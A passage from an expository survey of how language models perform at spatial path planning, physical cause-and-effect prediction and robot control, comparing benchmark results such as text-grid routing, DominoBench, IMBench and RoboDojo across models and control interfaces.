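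### What a Python interpreter repairs

With Python, GPT-4.1 became nearly perfect at calculating distances but only half as good at finding paths as it was without Python. The distance task is to calculate how far apart the centres of two shapes are, and a standard formula gives each centre from the shape's corners. GPT-4.1 generally chose the method without help. Its mistakes on irregular shapes were in the many sums and divisions, which Python does correctly.

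No single formula gives a collision-free path, so the program has to represent the room, merge overlapping objects, leave space around them, search for a route, and handle special cases. An interpreter will run the model's program even if it calculates the wrong thing. In one room, a dishwasher could slide 1.96 m, but the model's program returned zero because the dishwasher was already touching another object or the wall, and the program treated contact as a collision. Another program looked for the largest empty rectangle by trying a limited set of positions and rotations. It found one of 5.57 m² but missed one of 7.57 m².

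The drone from the example could have a similar problem. Suppose a program has the correct obstacle position but measures the clearance only at the start and end of the flight. It correctly gets 2.4 m and 1.4 m but misses the point in between where the clearance is 0.2 m.

Python did help with several tasks that involve more than arithmetic, such as checking whether a new object fits. On 200 of the generated rooms, though, it lowered GPT-4.1's score on the sliding task from 56.5% to 48% and on free floor area from 41% to 28.5%. These rooms have simple shapes, so there were fewer arithmetic errors for Python to correct. Rodionov and colleagues' examples of faulty programs come from the sliding and rectangle tasks, so the cause of the drop on paths is less certain. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer models write far better code. They might well write a correct path search, but the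 program would still need the right obstacle positions.

### Routes on text grids

A simpler way to test path planning is to draw a map with text characters. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Safety Not Found (404)*, used maps in which S marks the start, G the goal, # an obstacle and a full stop a free cell. The model had to redraw the map with its route and list the route's coordinates. Each model attempted each map 100 times.

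GPT-5 succeeded every time on the easy, normal and hard maps. Gemini 2.0 Flash always solved the easy map but never the other two, and GPT-4o scored 80%, 0% and 0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66%, 93% and 73%, doing worst on the easy map. An attempt also counted as a failure if the model damaged the map while copying it, which wouldn't matter to a robot that only needs the coordinates. But many of the routes from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o also stopped partway. GPT-5's perfect scores show that it was consistent on these maps, but they are weaker evidence about maps in general.

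The way a map is written as text can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 to 86% of small mazes when the text listed which cells were connected, but only 16 to 34% when the text showed the maze as a grid. With a grid, the model has to work out the connections from the arrangement of the characters. Changing only the syntax matters much less. When Rodionov and colleagues converted room descriptions from the JSON data format to XML, accuracy changed by no more than about five points.

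People who use robots don't write such careful prompts. In *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dicke (2026) studied instructions from 226 engineering students who were new to controlling robots through language models. The students asked for a route past obstacles to three checkpoints on a 13-by-7 grid. The harness added a text description of the map and the rules. The same instructions went to two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first.

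| Outcome (% of prompts) | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Complete route without violations | 22.0 | 51.5 |
| Route with at least one collision | 61.0 | 31.7 |
| Refusal to give a route | 4.1 | 5.1 |

A collision here means that the planned route entered a cell with an obstacle. A program detected these collisions on the map, and no robot hit anything. The routes planned by the reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had about half as many collisions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also larger and newer.

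Dicke concludes that the reasoning model tended to refuse a request rather than produce an unsafe plan. The figures for this task give little support to that conclusion, because both models refused about equally often and Gemini 2.5 Pro still planned a path with a collision for nearly a third of the prompts. When the task was made harder, with four checkpoints to visit in a fixed order and no cell to enter twice, Gemini's refusals rose to 15.9% and its success rate dropped to 22.0%.

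More detailed instructions helped on this harder task. Prompts that gave at least three coordinates of the route succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with about 15% for prompts that stated only the goal. On the original task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had done slightly better when the prompt stated only the goal.

Phrases such as "I made a mistake" or "I cannot proceed" in the model's reasoning may also be a warning sign. On the hardest task, 94.6% of runs without such phrases succeeded, compared with 7.1% of runs with three. The phrases may only indicate a hard problem, since longer reasoning gives more opportunities for them, but a harness could still use them to decide which plans should be checked more closely.

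### Giving a model a workspace for geometry

In most of these tests, the model had to track the scene in its written reasoning. Researchers have tried to give models a more orderly way to do this.

In *One Cognitive Loop Is Enough*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 143,000 examples to work through spatial problems in four written steps called observe, orient, decide and act. To work out where one point lies relative to another, the model writes down the difference in coordinates, converts it to a direction and distance, compares these with the possible answers, and picks one. On a task that requires tracking coordinates over several rounds of conversation, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 72.1% to 95.1%. On repeated mental rotation, it improved only from 42.8% to 63.9%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 99.9%. The training examples and the test were built in similar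 ways, which probably helped the trained models.

Prompting alone also worked. Leading GPT-5 through the four steps raised its score on the coordinate-tracking task from 49.8% to 87.0%. The researchers list GPT-5 among the models without extended reasoning. Models that reason before answering may not need this prompting, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least 93% on all of the benchmark's 13 tasks without it.

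A model that keeps a written record can still calculate a heading and then not use it, as GPT-4o did. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) store the scene as numbers outside the text. In November 2026, they added a workspace to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The workspace holds each object's position, rotation and size, and a 32-number code for its shape. When the text describes an object moving, the model outputs a change to these numbers, and the workspace keeps the result for the next step.

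Suppose a triangle is at (−0.6, 0), a cup is at (0.2, 0), and the triangle moves 0.8 to the right. The model could calculate the triangle's new position in text without using the workspace. To prevent this, Magnan and Kozlowski hide all earlier text before the model answers, so it can only use the current state of the objects in the workspace. They can also test whether the workspace matters by replacing its contents with random values and checking whether the answers fail. They report that the model depends on the workspace when answering spatial questions.

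The shape codes come from a separate network trained to predict the distance from any point to an object's edge, with negative values for points inside it. Calculating clearance requires similar information. The workspace is so far two-dimensional, but planning for a drone must also account for height.

### What a conventional path planner guarantees

Robots were finding paths around obstacles long before language models existed. One common method, A* (pronounced "A star"), dates from 1968. The planner starts with a map divided into cells. It enlarges each obstacle by the machine's radius plus the required clearance, so that it can treat the machine as a single point, and blocks every cell the enlarged obstacle touches.

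From the start, the planner explores neighbouring cells and gives each one a score:

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to that cell, and *h* is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, usually the straight-line distance. The planner continues from the cell with the lowest *f*. It stops when that cell is the goal or when no cells are left to explore.

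A straight line is never longer than the real route, so *h* never overestimates, which guarantees that A* returns the shortest route on the grid. If A* runs out of cells, no route exists on that grid. None of the language models above offers such a guarantee, even those that scored 100%. Rodionov and colleagues used A* with a clearance of 15 cm to calculate the reference paths for their benchmark. They suggest connecting language models to planners and other geometry programs to make up for the models' weaknesses with collisions and clearance.

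In the drone example, a planner that requires 0.5 m of clearance enlarges the obstacle's radius to 1.3 m. The straight flight passes 1 m from the obstacle's centre, so the planner has to find another route. Flying through (2.4, 4, 1.5) keeps a clearance of about 0.57 m and adds only 7 cm to the 5 m flight.

The guarantee holds only if the map is accurate. If the map wrongly places the obstacle at (5, 2, 1.5), the planner will return the original straight line, and the drone will pass 0.2 m from the real obstacle. The planner needs the position and shape of every obstacle in one frame of reference, and the obstacles have to stay where they are. The machine also has to follow the route closely and be able to stop in time. Large cells can hide a narrow gap the machine could have used, while small cells make the search slower.

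Robot arms need a different kind of planner. The elbow can hit something even if the gripper's path is clear, so the planner has to consider all the joints together. An arm with seven joints and 72 possible angles for each has about 10 trillion combinations. Planners for arms therefore often try random combinations and connect those that are free of collisions. These planners offer a weaker guarantee. If a path exists and is not too narrow, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the search continues, but the basic methods cannot prove that no path exists.

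If its map had included the microwave door, such a planner would have rejected the attempts described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra tried to grasp the mug from above, and looked for another way to reach it.

### What is left for the model

When a planner works out the route, the model still has to turn an instruction into a goal, decide which objects the robot may touch or move, and respond if the planner finds no route. Depth cameras and other sensors can supply the obstacle positions, and a conventional program can convert them to the room's frame of reference. This avoids the heading error in the drone example, as long as the drone's heading is correct.

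Han and colleagues tested how models treat gaps in a map, using two maps in which question marks stood for unknown cells. On the first map, the goal could be reached without crossing any unknown cells, and GPT-5 assumed every time that they were impassable. On the second, every route to the goal crossed at least one, and GPT-5 was correct in 93% of attempts. In 27% of attempts, it stated that no path existed if unknown cells were impassable. In the other correct attempts, about two thirds of the total, it must have taken a route through an unknown cell.

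Han and colleagues accepted both answers, as long as the model stuck to its assumption. The two answers have very different consequences on a real robot, since an unknown cell may contain a wall. A conventional planner handles unknown cells with a fixed rule that an engineer can set in advance. If the model makes the choice, the same map can lead to a cautious answer on one run and a risky one on the next.

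A path planner also can't check whether the goal makes sense. In another of their tests, a building was on fire and the model had to choose one of four directions. In the harder version, the user also had important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 attempts. In 32 it directed the user to the documents, and in one to a server room that was listed as an answer option but wasn't in the description of the situation. A path planner would have calculated a collision-free route to any of these places.

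The server-room result is a single answer, and all 100 attempts used the same prompt, so the percentages don't measure how often models would make such a choice in other emergencies. Results varied by model. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time, GPT-4o chose it in 98 attempts, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, chose it in 46. When the prompt didn't mention the thesis materials, all five models chose the exit in every attempt.

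## Predicting what an action will cause

A path planner can bring a gripper safely to the bottom book of a stack, but it does not calculate what happens to the other books when the gripper pulls. In tests with pictures and videos, general-purpose models often identify the right objects and conditions but still predict the wrong outcome. The best evidence from late 2026 suggests that the strongest models mainly struggle to work out the quantity that determines the outcome.

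### Three questions about a stack of books

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal understanding, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a robot, association means knowing what usually goes with what, intervention means predicting what will happen if it takes an action, and counterfactuals mean working out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

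A robot might have to fetch the bottom book from a stack of four on a table. An association question might be whether the stack is likely to fall, given that it leans. Leaning stacks fall more often than straight ones, and a model can learn this from text or pictures without learning why.

An intervention question is about the effect of an action, such as the robot pulling out the bottom book of a stack. Here the effect depends on how quickly the robot accelerates the book. Friction can accelerate the upper books by at most *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *μ* = 0.3, that is about 2.9 m/s². If the gripper accelerates the bottom book more gently than this, the whole stack moves together. At 10 m/s², the bottom book slides out from under the others. By the time it has slid 10 cm relative to them, they have moved about 4 cm. If the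 books are 20 cm deep, the edge of the bottom book is then under the middle of the upper ones, and they start to tip.

A counterfactual question is about a particular attempt that has already happened. For example, after a robot pulls a book out of a stack and the upper books fall to the floor, someone might ask whether they would have stayed up if a second arm had held them. Answering requires keeping everything else about the attempt the same and changing only the second arm. If somebody knocked the table over during the pull, the books would probably have fallen anyway, even though holding a stack usually helps.

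A model could learn from text alone that leaning stacks tend to fall, that pulling out the bottom book tends to topple the rest, and that a second hand helps. It couldn't learn from text alone whether a particular stack rests against a wall or whether somebody knocked the table over. A question about the effect of an action may therefore test only the model's memory of what usually happens.

### What a prediction needs

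The outcome of the pull depends on several physical conditions, and a single image shows only some of them.

| Condition | Question about the stack | What a single image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Which books rest on the bottom one? | Usually visible |
| Contact | Will the fingers touch only the bottom book? | Visible unless something hides the gap |
| Friction | Will the upper books slide or come along? | A guess from the material |
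| Mass | How hard does the gripper have to pull? | A guess from size and material |
| Containment | Does a wall, shelf or box hold the books in place? | Usually visible |
| Order | What has to happen before the pull? | Depends on the goal and the other answers |

Mass cancels out of the calculation of whether the upper books slide, but the force needed for the pull depends on it. If each book weighs 1 kg, the fast pull takes about 31 newtons, and a gripper that can't hold on against that force will slip off.

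Doing steps in the right order can make a precise prediction unnecessary. A robot that first lifts the upper books off one at a time hardly needs to know the friction between them. The wrong order can ruin a plan whose steps are all reasonable, as when GPT-6 Astra opened the drawer before fetching the bowl.

### Questions about causes

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on Pearl's levels of causation. Its 3,062 multiple-choice questions about images and short videos fall into four domains. Perception questions, such as whether some cups can be nested, correspond to association. Anticipation questions ask what will happen next, such as whether a car will collide. Intervention questions ask what would happen if something in the scene were changed, and goal-orientation questions ask which action would achieve a result.

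Tang and colleagues assign anticipation and intervention to Pearl's level of intervention, and goal orientation to counterfactuals, but these categories match Pearl's levels only loosely. One intervention question asks whether a defender would have blocked the ball if he could jump a metre higher, which is a counterfactual. One goal-orientation question asks which tool to use to take a toy car apart, which doesn't require looking back at a past event.

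Averaged over the four domains, GPT-4o answered 58.9% of questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 57.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.3%. Experts also drew a causal graph for each question, with arrows from causes to effects, and GPT-4o checked how many of the graph's objects and arrows appeared in each model's written explanation. GPT-4o's own explanations mentioned 68% of the objects but only 28% of the arrows. Models can understand a link without mentioning it, so the 28% may underestimate GPT-4o's understanding. All of these models are at least a year old.

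Training Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, on correct answers alone raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 53.5% to 67.6% but lowered the share of the graphs' arrows in its explanations from 21% to 9%. Training it on explanations that followed the graphs raised accuracy to 70.7% and the share of arrows to 26%. A model trained to give bare answers may simply explain less, but its higher accuracy is not evidence that it learned the causes.

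### Causal-Plan and its control without images

Song, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, tested newer models with Causal-Plan, a benchmark of 1,200 questions. Most of the material comes from videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint while cooking, assembling things or working in factories. The questions cover four areas:

- Executability asks what must be true before an action can start.
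- Effects includes questions about what the action changes.
- Composition asks how steps depend on each other, for example why someone has to take the lid off a container before washing the inside.
- Robustness asks for repairs to faulty plans, recovery from failures, and what would happen if a condition did not hold.

Executability and effects questions have four options, so guessing scores 25. In the other two areas, models write their own answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol scores from 0 to 100 against a reference answer and a list of criteria. The table also shows Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after training on a million questions made by the same process.

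| Area (score out of 100) | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 46.33 | 38.67 | 48.00 |
| Effects | 39.67 | 33.00 | 45.33 |
| Composition | 42.00 | 28.10 | 42.60 |
| Robustness | 44.17 | 33.13 | 45.17 |
| Overall | 43.04 | 33.23 | 45.28 |

The Astra result appears only in the later version of the paper. In every area, an earlier version gives GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro the same scores, to two decimal places, that the later version gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed2.1 Pro. Different models are unlikely to match so closely, so at least one version probably has the wrong model names, and comparisons with these models are unreliable. The two results for Qwen3-VL-8B are the same in both versions.

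To test whether models could answer from the text of the questions alone, Song and colleagues removed the videos, the images and the information derived from them. The overall score fell from 36.99 to 20.07 for the model listed as GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.18 to 19.42 for the one listed as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 45.28 to 22.90 for the trained model. On the four-option questions, all three did about as well as guessing. By contrast, models kept most of their accuracy without the images on the image benchmarks described earlier. Song and colleagues did not run this test on Astra.

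Ten experts who had helped design the tasks and marking criteria scored 86.97 on the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol marked their written answers too. Their score shows that the questions are answerable, but it doesn't show how well outsiders would do. The automatic marking is slightly generous, averaging 3 points more than three human experts gave on 900 answers.

The training result also needs care, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training questions and their step-by-step explanations, helped to score the model during the last stage of training, and marked half of the test. The model could have learned to give answers that GPT-5.6 Sol scores highly, but it also improved by 9 to 12 points on the multiple-choice areas, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not mark. The same training without the explanations reached 40.94, so the explanations account for roughly a third of the gain.

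On three other planning benchmarks, the trained model improved by only 3 to 5 points. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) tested whether models learn physics better by interacting with a scene. Models trained with either of its two methods did almost perfectly on the tasks they had practised, but did not reliably carry this over to new physical tasks.

### Missing physics or misread pictures

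A score of 43 has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the physical understanding to work out what an action changes. It may also understand the physics but miss a detail in the video, or choose a reasonable answer that the question's writer did not intend. The control without images does not rule out either explanation, because it only shows that the answers depend on the picture.

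*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) introduced a test that separates some of these causes. Each of its 854 drawings shows a chain reaction of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes on a visible grid. The model has to predict which of the people in the drawing a moving object will hit after someone pushes the first ball. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and spikes hang above a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and the spikes hit the person, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings is right about the person half the time, so knowing how chain reactions generally go doesn't help.

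Without hints, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about the deciding person in at most 75% of drawings. They got everyone's fate right in both drawings of a pair at most 40% of the time. Ferrara then changed the information they received:

- Exact coordinates in place of the picture raised the scores of the Claude 5.5 models by at most 6 points, so misreading the drawing explains few of their errors.
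- A hint about which step to examine also helped little.
- A written description of the deciding calculation, with the quantities it needs, raised accuracy on the deciding person to between 80% and 92%. Small open models stayed near chance when they saw the picture, even with this help.

These results favour a specific version of the first reading, in which the strongest models don't set up the calculation correctly on their own but can carry it out and apply the result. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain of events for the seesaw pair but got both drawings wrong, then got both right once it had the calculation.

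The last hint supplies both a method and numbers. Some of those numbers, such as a ball's speed on arrival, can't be read from a still image, so part of the improvement may come from having them. Ferrara also chose scenes close to a tipping point, so the scores don't show how models do when a heavy box plainly outweighs a light one. Clean drawings on a grid are also much easier to read than camera images, where misjudged depth and orientation remain a serious source of error.

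### Tests with video

Videos show how fast objects are moving, which still images can't. Physion is a set of 1,200 computer-generated test clips. Each clip stops early, and the viewer has to predict whether two particular objects will touch. Physion also includes answers from about 100 people for each clip.

In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared these answers with predictions from three vision models, none of which is a language model. They used about 8,000 other clips to train a small program to read predictions from each model's internal representation of the clip. The best model, V-JEPA2, reached 73.2% accuracy, and people averaged 74.2%.

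V-JEPA2 and people had similar overall scores, but their scores differed widely on some types of scene. V-JEPA2 did better on clips with linked objects, scoring 75.6% to people's 63.8%. People did better on rolling and sliding objects, at 87.7% to 75.9%, and on dominoes, at 68.7% to 58.2%. The model's prediction differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while the majority votes of two halves of the human group differed on 4.8%. Majority votes cancel out individual mistakes, so two single people would disagree far more often. Even so, a robot with V-JEPA2's abilities would make mistakes that a person watching it might not expect.

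Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. Events after the clip ended, such as the length of the collision chain, predicted where models and people disagreed better than anything visible in the clip. This correlation also fits other explanations, such as long chains simply being harder.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two newer video benchmarks that make shortcuts harder to use. IntPhys2 contrasts possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen or passes through a solid wall. In Minimal Video Pairs, a model must correctly answer the same question about two nearly identical videos that have opposite answers. A robot, however, must predict the result of its own push before making it, which is harder than recognising an impossible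 event.

### From answers to actions

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents the same problems both as questions and as tasks to carry out in a simulator. Each of the 35 tasks includes a complication. In one, a thin plate lies flat on a table and the gripper can't get its fingers under it, so the robot has to slide the plate to the table's edge and grasp it there.

The model had to identify the constraints and then propose a plan, and people graded both answers. GPT-5.5 also had to carry out 16 of the tasks by choosing from ready-made actions, and it received new images and force readings after each one. It did this once with ordinary camera images and once with the exact pose of every object.

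| Kind of task (GPT-5.5, %) | Constraints | Plan | Execution | Execution with exact poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and difficult grasps | 71.3 | 69.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving objects | 75.8 | 61.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect action, such as dominoes | 93.7 | 93.0 | 75 | 100 |
| Tool use | 90.6 | 75.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden objects | 94.2 | 94.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disturbances during the task | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 | 0 |
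| Balance | 80.5 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirrored images and typing | 8.3 | 8.3 | 15 | 50 |
| Average | 74.1 | 69.5 | 11.3 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.5 proposed a correct plan for over 90% of the hidden-object problems but completed none of those it attempted. Even with exact object poses, six of the eight rows of results were zero, so locating the objects was not the only obstacle. Maurya and colleagues found that every task requiring precise alignment, timing, tool use or balance failed in both settings. Knocking over a single row of dominoes succeeded every time because an imprecise push still works and the model can push again.

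The averages make the gap look slightly larger than it is. The averages for constraints and plans cover all 35 tasks, while the execution averages cover only 16 and weight each row equally, even though dominoes and similar tasks make up a larger share of the full set. The gap is reversed in the last row, where GPT-5.5 did badly on the questions about mirrored images and typing but then completed some of these tasks, perhaps because feedback after each action let it correct a wrong idea.

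Question design also affected these scores. Models often did better on the harder of two balancing problems because its instructions encouraged them to think about the centre of mass. Outside the mirrored-image and typing tasks, scores dropped most between identifying constraints and producing plans when the order or timing of steps mattered. In one such task, which required catching a sliding object, models identified 88 to 95% of the constraints, but most failed to produce a single workable plan.

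Running the 16 tasks cost about $1,800, so Maurya and colleagues tried only GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-6 Astra. With one model, they couldn't test whether models with higher question scores also act better. Song and colleagues couldn't either, because no robot carried out the plans in their test. For now, a low question score is a reason to check a model's plans for that kind of task, but a high score is weak evidence that the robot will succeed.

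A model's success at a task can also be a misleading sign of how well it predicts the effects of its actions. Maurya and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on demonstrations of a balancing task, and it succeeded in 71% of attempts. When they shifted the object's centre of mass, the model's success rate dropped to 12%.

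## How the type of command affects performance

Tests that run the same model on the same tasks through different control interfaces show how much the model's success depends on the kind of command it gives. Their results differ on whether named skills help, mainly because researchers have used "named skills" to mean very different things.

### What the model calculates at each level

Suppose an arm has two links, each 40 cm long, that move in a vertical plane. The upper arm is horizontal, the forearm points straight up, and the gripper holds a cup that must rise 10 cm.

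A model that commands torques has to account for the weight of everything the motors carry. If the upper arm weighs 2 kg, the forearm 1.5 kg and the cup 0.3 kg, the shoulder motor needs about 11 newton-metres just to hold the arm still. A model that left the cup out of its calculation would supply 9.8, and the arm would sink. The required torque also changes as the arm moves, so the model would have to recalculate it many times a second.

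If the model commands joint angles, a conventional controller works out the torques. The model still has to convert "10 cm up" into angles. With *θ*₁ as the shoulder's angle above the horizontal and *θ*₂ as the bend at the elbow, the gripper's position in metres is:

*x* = 0.4 cos *θ*₁ + 0.4 cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

*y* = 0.4 sin *θ*₁ + 0.4 sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

The arm starts at *θ*₁ = 0° and *θ*₂ = 90°. To lift the cup straight up, the shoulder has to rotate upward by 14.5° while the elbow straightens by 16.3°. Moving the shoulder alone would lift the gripper by 9 cm but pull it back by 11 cm. Many real arms have six or seven joints, which makes it much harder to convert a gripper movement into joint angles.

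If the model commands gripper positions, inverse kinematics computes the joint angles, and the model only has to add 10 cm to the gripper's height to lift a cup by that much. It still has to locate the cup and choose how to grip it. A named skill such as "pick up the cup" can handle both of those steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can too, but its learned motions may work poorly when the task differs from those in its training.

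### Motor commands, programs and walking controllers

Berman and colleagues compared several of these levels on two simulated robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints and the humanoid Unitree G1 with 29. Models without extended reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, while real-time control needs roughly 83, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow. The simulation was paused to remove this limit, so the results show what the models could do if speed were no obstacle.

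Motor commands were still difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced but could not get it to stand up from a collapsed position. Models did much better when they wrote a Python program to control the motors, because a program can react at full speed without waiting for the model. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs, although they were far behind when they commanded the motors directly. The models could learn from failed attempts, and only a few achieved robust balance on the first try. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the ground.

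GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, also struggled to produce whole-body motion. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra had to describe a humanoid's movement in detail for a separate controller to track. Each half-second of motion took 1,625 mutually consistent numbers. In the last of five attempts at an obstacle course, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5 m from the goal. With a specialised motion planner, the robot reached the goal in 13 seconds.

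Astra did better in another set of humanoid tasks, where it mostly chose walking speeds, turning rates or a few body positions, and trained controllers coordinated the limbs. It passed the benchmark's threshold for tasks including walking, crawling and getting through a maze, but failed at opening a door. Astra also received exact information about the robot's state and the layout of the task, so the simpler commands don't account for all of the difference.

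### Navigation with a ready-made gait

Berman and colleagues gave the models a ready-made walking controller for the simulated Go2, so the models could steer the robot without working out how to move its legs. Each model set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds and received an image from a forward-facing camera.

The eleven navigation tasks included finding a marked table, getting through a maze and passing through gaps of different widths. The combined score runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for partial progress on some tasks, so it is not a success rate. Mythos Preview did best, scoring 54 at its highest reasoning setting. At a low setting it scored 40, about the same as Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed with the amount of reasoning.

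Most of the remaining errors were failures to keep track of the robot's position, which explains why a compass helped every model. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but worse at getting around invisible walls, where it scored 3% compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

In the open-loop hallway task described earlier, the models generally failed at first but improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even with 20 practice runs. The models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than a general method of planning from a map.

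Berman and colleagues also asked models to steer a real Go2 once around an office hallway circuit. Every model failed, whatever harness and aids the researchers tried. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others turned too far or not far enough and went the wrong way.

### Supervising a VLA

With a robot arm, the alternative to direct control is often a vision-language-action model (VLA). In Berman and colleagues' simulated kitchen tasks, direct control succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of trials, depending on the model (the 5.5% was Mythos Preview, with 11 successes in 200 trials). Many attempts got partway through the task. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks.

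The researchers then had the models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. Every model had a far higher success rate this way than with direct control. But on these familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the models supervising it. Mythos Preview was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced good proposals too often.

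Supervision was more useful on three new tasks, none of which MolmoAct could complete alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of trials. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often as they had on familiar tasks, so they apparently did not notice when the VLA was wrong. Each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks.

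The Galbot Team made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra and the VLA π0.5. The table shows the success rates on three simulated benchmarks and splits the RoboCasa tasks by whether the VLA had trained on them. The team took the RoboDojo figure for the VLA alone from earlier published results and reweighted them to match its selection of tasks.

| Tasks (success rate, %) | VLA alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising the VLA |
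|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 two-armed tasks | 15.7 | 26.0 | 48.0 |
| RoboLab, 10 mostly pick-and-place tasks | 36.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 |
| RoboCasa, 15 mobile-robot tasks | 22.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| RoboCasa, single-step tasks from the VLA's training | 52.0 | 28.0 | 52.0 |
| RoboCasa, multi-step tasks from the VLA's training | 12.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| RoboCasa, multi-step tasks new to the VLA | 4.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 |

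The VLA helped most where its learned motions suited the task. It had trained on demonstrations of RoboDojo's tasks, which require two arms and careful contact. It had no such training for RoboLab, where the tasks are mostly simple and Astra could already do them alone. The same pattern appears in RoboCasa, where Astra did better with the VLA on tasks the VLA had trained on, but better alone on new ones. Overall, Astra's RoboCasa results with and without the VLA differed by four successes in 75 attempts, which could easily be chance.

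Unlike MolmoAct, π0.5 had a higher overall success rate with supervision on all three benchmarks. One likely reason is that π0.5 often failed alone, which left more for a supervisor to correct. Another possible reason is that its supervisor, Astra, is newer than the models that supervised MolmoAct. These tests can't separate the two explanations. Astra's supervision still lowered the success rate on some tasks. On two RoboCasa tasks, setting up a mug at a coffee machine and washing lettuce, the VLA alone succeeded in five of ten attempts, while Astra failed every time, with or without the VLA.

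A VLA may also fail to follow an instruction that differs from its training. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions in familiar scenes so that the robot had to handle a different object. Across three groups of these tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, while a system in which language models wrote the robot's program succeeded in 14 to 18%. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions instead of changing the instructions, π0.5 did better than that system on two of the three groups.

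### Eleven settings on one benchmark

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of interfaces for GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra, π0.5 and combinations of the two on RoboDojo. In the basic setting, Astra received colour images and the robot's state, then output one absolute gripper position at a time. The token counts appear to be averages per attempt, and the researchers estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar.

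| Setting | Success rate (%) | Astra's tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Astra alone** | | |
| Joint angles | 9.72 | 1.120 |
| Gripper positions, one at a time | 15.56 | 2.560 |
| Direction and distance of each movement | 18.06 | 1.908 |
| Gripper positions, always four at a time | 11.39 | 0.435 |
| Gripper positions, one to four as Astra chooses | 20.00 | 1.146 |
| Gripper positions, with demonstrations | 29.67 | 9.567 |
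| **With the VLA** | | |
| VLA alone | 6.91 | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, VLA acts without review | 5.83 | 0.387 |
| Astra reviews each proposed movement | 23.61 | 7.664 |
| Astra reviews four proposed movements at a time | 25.83 | 2.796 |
| Astra reviews proposals, with demonstrations | 54.17 | 19.335 |

When Astra worked alone, its success rate was lowest with joint-angle commands, probably because it had to convert each movement into angles itself. Dividing the task into subgoals did not help when the VLA then acted without review. Combining Astra with the VLA helped because Astra checked the VLA's proposed movements, which the harness had converted from joint angles into gripper positions.

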